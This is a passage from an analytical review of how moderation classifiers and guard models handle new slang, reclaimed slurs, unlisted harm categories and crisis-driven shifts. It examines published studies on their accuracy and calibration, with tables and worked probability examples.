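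Something like this may have happened in June 2020, when YouTube blocked the chess podcaster Antonio Radić's channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of black against white was responsible. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate speech classifiers, one trained on Twitter posts and the other on a white supremacist forum, on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. They checked 1,000 of the flagged comments by hand: 82.4% were false alarms, 11.9% were hate speech and the rest were unclear. They suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" triggered the classifiers.

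The classifiers flagged few comments. The Twitter-trained one flagged 1.25%, and about 87% of a sample of those flags were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged roughly 1.1% of all comments. It could therefore be about 99% accurate on chess comments even though most of its flags were wrong. The study did not report confidence scores, so readers cannot tell how many false alarms would have led to automatic removal.

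### New spellings, new meanings and reclaimed words

Unfamiliar language comes in at least three forms, and they should affect a model's confidence differently.

A classifier may remain confident when a post contains an invented word or a new spelling, even though the unusual sequence of fragments should in principle lower its confidence. This can happen because training rewards the classifier only for separating harmful posts from harmless ones, not for detecting new words. Typos, usernames and brand names also produce unusual fragments, and most posts that contain them are harmless, so a classifier can learn to treat such fragments as weak evidence that a post is safe.

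An old word with a new coded meaning leaves no such trace. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet", that gained a derogatory sense while keeping their ordinary one. A model that has learned both senses should be less confident about a short post that fits either. If it has learned only the old sense, only a mismatch with the surrounding words might lower its confidence, and a coded post such as "Fresh pancakes, message me" contains little mismatch.

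Reclaimed slurs are words that members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. The model may have learned such a word well, but the correct label depends on who is speaking, which may not be clear from the text. If group members write 60% of the posts with a certain wording and hostile outsiders write 40%, the right harm score for that wording is 0.4, so the model should be only 60% confident that such a post is harmless. But if the training examples of the slur were mostly hostile, the model will give a much higher harm score. Training on majority-vote labels can make this worse, because a post that split annotators three to two gets the same label as one they all agreed on.

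Sending only low-confidence posts to human reviewers can treat groups unequally. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that this approach works only if confidence tracks correctness equally well across groups. If a model has 0.95 confidence in its errors on one group's posts and 0.6 in its errors on everyone else's, reviewers will correct only the errors made at 0.6.

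### Hatevolution: 20 models and changing language

The most systematic test of how models handle changing language scores their labels but does not measure their confidence. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 language models and moderation services two tasks. The first used English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, drawn from a Singapore dataset, with F1 computed separately for hateful and harmless posts in each year.

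Most models' F1 scores fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones over the period. The researchers argue that models rely too much on a word's older meanings, such as "gammon" for ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

The falling F1 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because F1 also depends on how many of the posts are hateful. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called every post harmless. If so, its F1 on harmless posts is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is their share of the sample. Solving for *s* gives a hateful share of about 50% in 2017 but only 29% in 2022. One can use these shares to estimate the error rates behind the published F1 values.

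| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Estimated miss rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 51%, 51% | 44%, 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 19%, 19% | 31%, 36% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72, 0.50 | 21%, 30% | 41%, 45% |

The paper uses mT0-large to illustrate the decline, but that model's error rates seem not to have changed. GPT-4o raised more false alarms in 2022 without missing more hate. Only FLAN-T5-large's results fit the explanation that newer hate is harder to recognise. So the yearly experiment shows that some models got worse, but much of the general pattern probably comes from the changing mix of posts.

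The second task isolates new words better. In each of its 341 sentence pairs, a recent coinage replaces one ordinary word in the original without changing the meaning, so the label should stay the same. The coinages date from 2020 to 2023 and include old words with new senses and blends such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large highest at 16%. GPT-4o changed 9.4% and Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, changed 2.9%. Blends and similar formations caused the most changes on average.

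A changed label shows that the harm score crossed the decision boundary, but not how far it moved. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a change even though both posts would go to a reviewer, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't count even though it moves a post from automatic removal into the review band. These results also don't distinguish the trivial drop from 0.52 to 0.48 from the most dangerous change for a platform, a drop from above 0.5 to below 0.1.

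A low rate of changed labels can be misleading. Three models never changed a label because they gave every sentence the same one. Most of the new words are also harmless in themselves, so the test mainly measures whether a new word affects the model's output, rather than whether the model can detect coded hate.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also checked whether scores on four standard hate speech benchmarks predict performance on the two tasks. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to +0.19, compared with an average of 0.36 among the standard benchmarks themselves. A high rank on a standard benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model copes with changing language. The researchers interpret the mostly negative values as a misalignment between the two kinds of test, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. With so few models, most of the comparisons can't show whether the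 true relationship is moderately negative, absent or weakly positive.

### Simulated drug slang

A study of drug slang is closer to the "zorbies" example. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated tweets that contained the same eight ambiguous words, such as "smack" and "blues". They replaced those words with names of Pokémon characters, then asked GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each tweet referred to opioid use. Both sets contained the replacement names, so the models could not identify the opioid tweets from the names alone.

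On the original tweets, the models' accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%. After the replacement, the models found only 58.7% of the opioid tweets on average. Yet precision, the share of flagged tweets that were about opioids, stayed between 92.4% and 100%. Almost all the new errors were therefore missed opioid tweets, as we would expect from the mechanism above.

These averages correspond to about 47 opioid tweets found, 33 missed and one false alarm. A "yes" was right about 98% of the time, but a "no" was right only about 71% of the time (79 out of 112). A model that gave its "no" answers a confidence of 0.95 would have been overconfident in them by about 0.24. The study didn't record confidence scores, so the actual gap is unknown.

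The models could answer "unsure", which is a crude way of expressing low confidence. But for the simulated slang, the researchers counted "unsure" as "not opioid-related", so the results don't show how many of the misses were "unsure" answers. In the tests on real tweets, the models differed in how often they gave that answer. "Fenty" can mean fentanyl or a makeup brand, and the human annotator couldn't decide about 40 of the tweets containing it. The models answered "unsure" for at most three of those 40 and called nearly all the others unrelated to opioids. They answered "unsure" more often for "smack": of 102 tweets that the annotator was unsure about, GPT-4 gave that answer for 42, GPT-5 for 36, Claude for 22 and Gemini for 4. So language models sometimes signal doubt about ambiguous slang, but not reliably, and a platform would benefit only if it treated "unsure" as a reason for review.

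Encouragingly, every model in the experiment found more than half of the opioid tweets using context alone, whereas a search using a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found 10%. The test may not represent completely new words, though. Pokémon names were surely in the models' training data, so the replacements are more like old words with a new meaning than invented words. The surrounding text also came from people using established slang, and sellers who want to avoid attention may give fewer clues.

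### Coded hate in commercial services

Many smaller sites buy moderation from services that return a harm score for each text they receive. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five such services in 2024. One of their four datasets was ToxiGen, which contains mostly machine-written statements that insult a group without using slurs. One statement, for example, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

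The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text receives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measures how well the scores separate hateful texts from harmless ones, but not whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

| Service | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Ranking of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 0.87 |
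| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 0.79 |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.4% | 63.9% | 0.67 |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

The miss rate reported for OpenAI is doubtful. Half of the texts are hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false-alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts but still ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 83% of the time. It detected signs of coded hate but mostly scored these texts below the decision threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that threshold settings explain some of the errors. If a site's model ranks texts well but gives them low scores, a lower threshold would catch more coded hate but also raise more false alarms. A review band would catch many of the missed texts if they scored just below the threshold, but not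 if they scored close to zero. The published ranking figures don't show where they scored.

The services also over-flagged harmless text that mentioned certain groups. Google's service labeled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, although half of them were harmless. The researchers concluded that services often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, much as the classifiers in the chess study appeared to do.

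These results concern accuracy and ranking, and coded hate isn't the same as new slang. The sentence about melanin shows that a model can miss an insult even when every word is familiar, so some errors on new slang may have little to do with the new word.

### Reclaimed slurs and continuous scores

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare a model's continuous scores with the degree of disagreement among people. It tested four guard or moderation models, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

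The models agreed poorly with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which nearly every model did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

Chance and Chang then plotted the hate and harassment scores from OpenAI's Omni-Moderation against the share of annotators who called each post derogatory. If the scores matched community opinion, a post that one annotator in five called derogatory would score around 0.2. Many reclaimed posts scored well above that, while many derogatory posts, especially those with the slur aimed at women, had hate scores near zero. A score that low would normally keep a derogatory post out of human review.

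This is not quite a calibration test, as Chance and Chang acknowledge. Omni-Moderation estimates hate and harassment, while the annotators judged whether a slur was reclaimed. The annotators also had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets, which a platform's model usually can't know. A high score for a reclaimed post may therefore be reasonable for a system that has only the text, but having only the text would call for a middling score and human review rather than a confident decision.

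*SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, also supports the finding that reclaimed words cause false alarms. Several toxicity classifiers misjudged examples containing reclaimed slurs more often than examples containing other slang.

### Confidence on new slang remains largely unmeasured

Youth slang would be a good test of whether models are less confident about unfamiliar words. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by people born from 2010 onwards, such as "let him cook", which can be praise or mockery. They asked GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 to explain each expression, say how its meaning varies between platforms, and identify possible risks.

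| Group | Basic meaning | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 35% |
| Four language models | 58–68% | 33–42% |

The models explained most expressions correctly but recognised fewer than half of the risks. A model can therefore have a roughly correct definition of a phrase and still miss its use as an insult. The 12 moderators did no better than the models, so sending such posts to human reviewers helps only if they understand the slang. The young users' lead is probably somewhat inflated, because people of the same age had validated the correct answers. The study reports no confidence scores.

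We found no published test that records both confidence and accuracy on newly coined slang, although one may exist. The nearest evidence is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which asked language models for their confidence on HateCheck, a standard set of hate speech test sentences. Confidence distinguished correct answers from errors well for GLM (0.925) and DeepSeek (0.904), but less well for MiniMax (0.778). MiniMax gave 84% of its wrong answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, so reviewing only the answers below 0.9 would have caught at most 16% of its errors. HateCheck dates from 2021 and doesn't focus on new slang, so this result shows that a model can make most of its errors at high confidence even on established test sentences. It is unknown whether GLM and DeepSeek would keep their advantage on a word coined last month.

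### Larger models, newer data and supplied definitions

Larger and newer models recognise more slang. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a list of 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of supposedly low status. Their test had 490 harmful sentences using such terms and 134 harmless sentences using other new expressions. They also sorted the terms by whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, already recognised them.

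| System | Harmful sentences found | Terms known to Qwen2.5-7B | Terms unknown to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 90% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to search the web | 93% | 92% | 94% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model found 78% of the harmful sentences and the smaller one 62%. Newer models generally did better still. GPT-4o's errors were again one-sided. Its published accuracy implies that it missed 216 of the 490 harmful sentences but wrongly flagged none of the 134 harmless ones. On ordinary toxic text without new slang, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% and Gemini's was 92%, so a test on familiar content would not have revealed the difference between them.

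Even Gemini's result doesn't show that the problem is solved. The researchers included a term only if the first page of web search results already showed its toxic meaning. By then, a recent model may have seen the term in training, and a search tool can find it. A word that dealers coined last week would have been excluded, so the test provides little evidence about the period when platforms are most exposed. The study also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Gemini was less confident on the 8% it missed.

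*Hatevolution* gives further reasons to doubt that larger models or newer training data reliably help. Labels still changed even though the training data of many of its models overlapped with the years in which the new words appeared. The largest version of FLAN-Alpaca changed its label in 14% of pairs, compared with only 4% for the next largest, although the smaller one also failed to give a usable answer to 11% of the sentences with new words.

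Giving a model a definition can fill a gap in its knowledge. With web search, Qwen2.5-7B's detection rate on terms it hadn't known rose from 52% to 94%, though it had also been trained on other terms from the same list. Definitions help less when a word's meaning depends on the speaker. Chance and Chang gave their models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved the labels of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat.

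When the researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average harm score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to a general drop in scores rather than to a better distinction between the two uses, although the larger drop on reclaimed posts suggests that the distinction also improved slightly. If the thresholds stayed the same, the added sentence would keep more reclaimed posts up, but also more derogatory ones.

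## Harms that the model's categories do not cover

A new kind of harm may not fit any of a moderation model's categories. New slang for drugs is different, because a platform with a rule against drug sales already has a category for those posts. Suppose teenagers start daring each other to hold their breath until they faint, and the platform's model scores posts only for drug sales, threats and scams. The model can correctly give the dares low scores in all three categories while the posts stay up and spread.

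### How correct scores produce a wrong decision

A moderation model might score the post "Hold your breath till it goes black, film it, tag three friends" at 0.02 for drug sales, 0.05 for threats and 0.03 for scams. These scores are reasonable because the post doesn't sell anything, threaten anyone or ask for money. The simplest design uses only the highest score, here 0.05, so the system allows the post with a confidence of 0.95.

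The mistake lies in treating "breaks none of these three rules" as "safe". Let *h* be the probability that a post breaks a listed rule, and *u* the probability that a post breaking no listed rule is harmful in some other way. Then

P(harmful) = h + (1 − h) × u

The system estimates *h* and treats *u* as zero, which is nearly correct for most posts. But if 40% of posts that read like this one promote the challenge, *u* is 0.4. With *h* at 0.05, the true probability of harm is then 0.43, which would put the post in the review band.

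Some models instead divide a total probability of 1 between the listed harms and "safe". With the same three harm scores, "safe" gets the remaining 0.90. The new harm has no category of its own, so the model assigns most of the probability to "safe".

Checking calibration doesn't expose the problem if the checkers use the same three categories, because they would label the post as breaking no rule and count the decision as correct. Nothing in such labels would cause temperature scaling to lower the model's confidence. A catch-all score for "other harm" might help a little, but developers can train it only on odd cases they already know about.

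Even careful lists of harms have gaps. When Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) labeled real conversations between young people and chatbots for *YouthSafe*, they used an earlier list of 84 risks and had to add seven more, including chatbots introducing sexual undertones unprompted.

### One safe/unsafe score, or a written policy

A model with a single safe/unsafe output can flag a fainting challenge post without having a category for it, if the text resembles the model's unsafe examples, such as encouragement to self-harm. Otherwise, the model labels the post "safe" by default, as it does with an unknown word.

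A model that applies a written policy can miss a harm for two reasons that look identical in a table of errors. If the policy omits fainting challenges, "no violation" is the correct answer under that policy, and the fault lies with the policy. Some of ShieldGemma's misses have this cause. If the policy names fainting challenges, but the model's training data contained few examples and it answers "no violation" with 0.95 confidence, the model is overconfident. Adding a sentence to the policy fixes the omission but may do little for a model that doesn't recognise the harm.

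*YouthSafe* gives some idea of how much each problem contributes. Its test set has 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots, 1,852 of them risky. About a quarter come from real chat logs, and a language model generated the rest. Some risks are familiar, such as abusive language, but others include manipulation, emotional over-reliance and harm to social development. Yu and colleagues ran three open guard models twice, once with each guard's own categories and once with 11 categories written for young users. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

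| Guard | Miss rate, own categories | Miss rate, youth categories | False-alarm rate, own categories | False-alarm rate, youth categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 65% | 56% | 6% | 10% |
| Aegis | 55% | 34% | 12% | 23% |

Naming these harms in a custom list cut Aegis's misses by about two-fifths and WildGuard's by one-seventh. It made almost no difference to Llama Guard 3, which either makes little use of a custom list or doesn't detect these harms even when the list names them.

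Aegis improved with the new list, but its false-alarm rate nearly doubled. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, rose only from 0.850 to 0.856. This suggests that the new list mostly made Aegis flag more content, both harmful and harmless.

Random ranking would give an area of about 0.63 on this test, since 63% of the exchanges are risky. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81 while missing 92% of the risky exchanges. It must therefore have scored many of them higher than safe ones but below the threshold for flagging. The study doesn't report how far below, so it's unclear whether a review band would have caught them.

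Existing systems did worst on harms that lie in an exchange's effect on the young person rather than in its wording. The five that the researchers tested missed between 57% and 100% of developmental, social and learning harms, compared with 30% to 75% of toxic or abusive language. Training on examples helped more than naming the categories did. The researchers trained Aegis further on such conversations, and the resulting model missed only 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 21%. Its training dialogues came from the same generator as most of the test, which gave it an advantage.

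Some of the misses are debatable. In one exchange labeled as undue influence, a teenager hopes to marry someone and the chatbot replies that it might happen if he keeps putting in the effort. Letting this through may reflect a different standard of harm. Grooming and manipulation are also old harms that these guards' lists cover poorly, so the test measures gaps in coverage rather than how guards handle new harms.

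### Removing a harm from the training data

A more direct approach is to train a model without examples of a harm and then test it on that harm. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with LEG, a small classifier that labels a chatbot prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind an unsafe label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a set of prompts sorted by risk topic, and another on the same set without four randomly chosen topics.

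| Topic removed | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Implied miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 23%, 55% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 2%, 2% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 18%, 20% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 3%, 0% |

The implied miss rates assume that each topic's F1 was computed only on harmful prompts. False alarms then can't occur, and recall is F1/(2 − F1). The paper doesn't state this, but it would fit the experiment's aim, which is to test whether LEG labels these prompts unsafe.

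Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG generalises robustly to unseen topics, and the results support this for three of the four topics. But the test was easier than detecting a new kind of harm would be, because similar topics stayed in the training set. They removed the topic of false information and disinformation campaigns but kept a separate topic called "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". They also kept toxic language, cyberattacks and leaks of private information, which have something in common with the removed topics of violence and fraud. Detection collapsed on copyright, which does not closely resemble any of the remaining topics. Four topics are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if LEG relied on resemblance to the harms it had seen.

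LEG also builds on a general text model that was presumably trained on plenty of text about violence and fraud, so LEG had these concepts even though it lacked labeled examples of them.

If the scores cover only harmful prompts, a model that flagged everything would get 100 on every topic. When trained on all topics, LEG wrongly flagged only 5.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but Islam and Surdeanu don't report this figure for the version with topics removed. They also report no confidence scores, so the missed copyright prompts could have been near the decision boundary or far below it.

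In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard for text and images on category lists with random entries missing, so they withheld the names of harms rather than the examples. When the right category was absent, the guard had to report that nothing on the list fitted and suggest a name for the risk. Half of the category reward was for detecting that the category was missing, and up to half was for suggesting a name close in meaning to the missing one. They report that the method improved detection of such risks by 52.6%. But a category missing from one training item's list could appear in another's, so the guard did learn from examples of these harms. The result is therefore evidence about harms that a policy omits, whereas the LEG experiment concerns harms that a model hasn't learned.

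Other encouraging results use a looser definition of "unseen". *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 79.1% on ToxicChat and 85.7% on HarmBench for Roblox Guard 1.0, which was not explicitly trained on those sets' harm categories. *RSafe* (2025) uses WildGuard's test set to represent emerging categories because its own training data exclude that set. Most harms in these benchmarks are long established, so good results show that a guard can handle another research group's categories and writing style, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle a harm no group has yet listed.

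### Whether a general sense of harm is enough

Platforms arguably don't need a category for every new harm, because most new abuses involve injury, deception, coercion or exploitation in some form. A model that has learned what these have in common should treat the fainting challenge as possibly harmful even though no policy mentions it. LEG's results on violence and fraud fit this view, as does Llama Guard 3's better-than-random ranking of risks to young people.

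*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes Latent Guard, which uses a chatbot's internal representation of harmfulness to compare each prompt with a cluster of known harmful examples. The guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, and two of its versions did particularly badly on OpenAI Moderation. The paper suggests this is probably because the guard's small training set left out many kinds of harm, and proposes adding a few examples of the missing kinds, such as 50 from the "sexual" category. If so, the representation was less general than the word "harmfulness" suggests, although 50 examples is a small addition. The test sets also differ from the training data in style, so missing categories may not fully explain the results.

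Guard models perform unevenly even across harms that platforms have banned for years. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on items generated from the written policies of real companies and institutions. The standard deviation of F1 across categories was typically more than 10 points. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. About half of the items are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score roughly 0.67. The guards therefore missed most of the misrepresentation, and their ability to detect hate speech did not carry over to it.

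Llama Guard's coverage of harm categories has grown over successive versions. Between the first and fourth versions, F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692, and the average over 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in version 3 and fell to 0.734 in version 4. These scores measure only accuracy. Kang and colleagues chose not to use the guards' probabilities, partly because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

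Word choice may explain part of the unevenness. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words that LEG had marked as most unsafe in each prompt, LEG's F1 on one test set fell from 83.6 to 46.9. Requests for help with violence usually contain such words, but a request to copy a novel, a profile that impersonates someone or a chatbot message that flatters a lonely teenager may not, because the harm depends on who owns the text, who is writing or how old the reader is.

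The argument that models can recognize new harms by their resemblance to known ones is therefore probably right about new forms of violence and fraud, but weak for harms that depend on facts outside the text. A model might catch or miss the fainting challenge, because it encourages injury but is worded like any party game. None of these studies shows how confident a model is when a new harm does not resemble known ones.

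### New formats are not new harms

The most relevant measurements of confidence come from *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different kind of change by giving guards formats that many of them had not trained on. ATBench contains logs of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. PolicyGuardBench tests whether guards can tell if such a log breaks a supplied policy, and DynaBench does the same for other interactions. The table gives each guard's ECE.

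| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 0.350 | 0.376 | 0.154 |
| AgentDoG | 0.336 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.450 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| DynaGuard | 0.220 | 0.457 | 0.194 |

Every public guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on at least one unfamiliar format. The clearest comparison is the smaller Qwen3Guard, whose ECE was only 0.02 to 0.09 on ordinary prompts and replies in the same study. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but this guard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 0.04, which suggests that it confidently called nearly everything safe.

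A leak of private data is the same harm whether it appears in a chat message or on line 40 of an agent's log. So the result shows that good calibration on familiar material can disappear when only the presentation changes, but it can't show what happens to calibration when a new harm appears in an ordinary post. Pham and colleagues treat new content in a familiar format as a separate case and make no claim about entirely new areas of safety. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench are slightly more relevant because some of the rules they supply match no standard category of harm, but their tests don't separate the effect of an unusual rule from that of an unusual format.

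To remedy this, they trained the smaller Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats. The training penalised the model when its confidence on one version of a case differed from the average probability it gave the right answer on the other versions. It penalised excess confidence twice as heavily as too little. ECE on the three benchmarks fell to between 0.06 and 0.10. The method needs cases with known right answers, so it cannot be applied directly to a harm that nobody has identified.

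The researchers set a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the model would decide at least 80% of items alone. On the new formats, a version without the confidence training decided only 34% to 42% alone, so unfamiliar material did lower its confidence on many items. It also did better on the items it kept, with an F1 on ATBench of 0.875 among these and 0.660 overall. If a new harm had the same effect as a new format, many of the affected posts would reach a reviewer. But a post about a fainting challenge looks much more like an ordinary post than an agent's log does, so the model's confidence might not fall as much.

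### What a decisive test would measure

A test of new harms has to record the harm scores of the items a model misses. Suppose two models each find 45 of 100 harmful posts from a category that neither has seen, and the platform automatically allows posts that score below 0.1. Both models miss 55 posts, but the platform could automatically allow many more of one model's misses than the other's, depending on their scores.

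| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Found, score above 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Missed, score between 0.1 and 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| Missed, score below 0.1 | 5 | 50 |

Models A and B miss the same share of harmful posts, and if they also raise the same number of false alarms, they have the same F1. But the platform would leave up 5 harmful posts without review under model A and 50 under model B.

Researchers should remove a whole family of related harms, including near-duplicates under other names, from both the training and calibration examples. Ideally, these harms would have become common only after the underlying language model's training data ended. The posts should keep their usual format, and the test should include harmless lookalikes, such as breath-holding drills for swimmers, to expose a model that flags anything unusual.

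If a model reads a policy, researchers should test it twice, once with the harm named in the policy and once with it left out. Each post then needs one label for whether it breaks a written rule and another for whether people consider it harmful. A confidence of 0.98 may be justified for the claim that the fainting post breaks no listed rule, but not for the claim that the post is safe.

The results should include miss and false-alarm rates, ECE calculated separately for familiar and withheld harms, and the share of misses that score below the automatic-allow threshold. Error ranking should be tested on a mixture of both kinds of post, because a platform's reviewers have one queue and must divide their time between new harms and familiar borderline cases.

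Such a test would need about 400 missed posts for each kind of harm to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of misses that score below 0.1. If the model misses half of the harmful posts, that means collecting about 800 harmful posts for each kind. Small samples can mislead badly. *YouthSafe*, for example, has only nine test exchanges about impersonation, of which WildGuard missed none and Llama Guard 3 missed all.

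## What a sudden event does to scores and thresholds

New slang and new harms usually spread over weeks, but a war, a riot or a pandemic can change much of a platform's content within a day. In the first hours after a terrorist attack, more posts break the rules because some people celebrate it or threaten revenge. Users who normally post about football post about the victims. A flag emoji that was decoration last week may now be a taunt under one photo and a message of sympathy under another. Users may also invent coded words. The number of posts rises but the number of reviewers doesn't, and the platform may rewrite its rules at the same time.

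### When only the share of harmful posts changes

The effect of a changed share of harmful posts is the easiest to calculate. Bayes' rule splits the odds that a post *x* is harmful into two factors:

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The first factor measures how much more typical the post is of harmful content than of harmless content. The second is the overall odds of harm on the platform. If only the second factor changes, as in the earlier data breach example, multiplying the odds of the old score by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old gives the odds of the correct new score.

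If harmful posts rise from 1% to 8% of the total, the odds that a post is harmful rise by a factor of (0.08/0.92)/(0.01/0.99), or about 8.6. A calibrated harm score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 8.6 gives 2.15, which is a probability of 0.68. The table applies the same correction to other scores, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Old harm score | Correct score now | Outcome with the old score | Outcome with the correct score |
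|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | stays up | goes to a reviewer |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | stays up | goes to a reviewer |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | goes to a reviewer | goes to a reviewer |
| 0.60 | 0.93 | goes to a reviewer | comes down |

The model is now overconfident when it allows posts and underconfident when it flags them. When it allows a post with a score of 0.05, its confidence is 0.95, but only 69% of such decisions are right. When it flags a post with a score of 0.60, its confidence is 0.60, but 93% of such decisions are right.

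Because the correction keeps the harm scores in the same order, the platform can move its thresholds instead of correcting the scores. To act at true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it would set its thresholds on the old scores to about 0.013 and 0.51. Lowering a removal threshold in a crisis can therefore correct calibration without making the policy stricter.

All this assumes that harmful and harmless posts each look the way they did before. A crisis breaks this assumption, perhaps most of all for harmless posts, because witnesses, reporters and mourners share the same footage and use the same words as people who celebrate the violence. Suppose posts that look like the one with a score of 0.20 become ten times as common among harmless posts, but no more common among harmful ones. The first factor then falls to a tenth of its old value, and the correct odds are 0.25 × 8.6 / 10 = 0.215, a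 probability of 0.18. The old score was almost right by luck, and raising it to 0.68 would make it much less accurate.

The rise in harmful posts may also be concentrated in one topic. If 18% of posts are about the attack and 40% of those are harmful, while 1% of all other posts are, the average is again 8%. But a post on an unrelated topic, such as a cake recipe, is no more likely to be harmful than it was last week. A platform that multiplied all the odds by 8.6 would send some ordinary posts to reviewers who are already overwhelmed. Correcting separately for each topic or region would work better, but it requires fresh labels for each.

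### Comment moderation before and during COVID-19

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) measured a sudden change, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from roughly the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on other comments from the last eight months.

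| Test month | F1, trained on the first year | F1, trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

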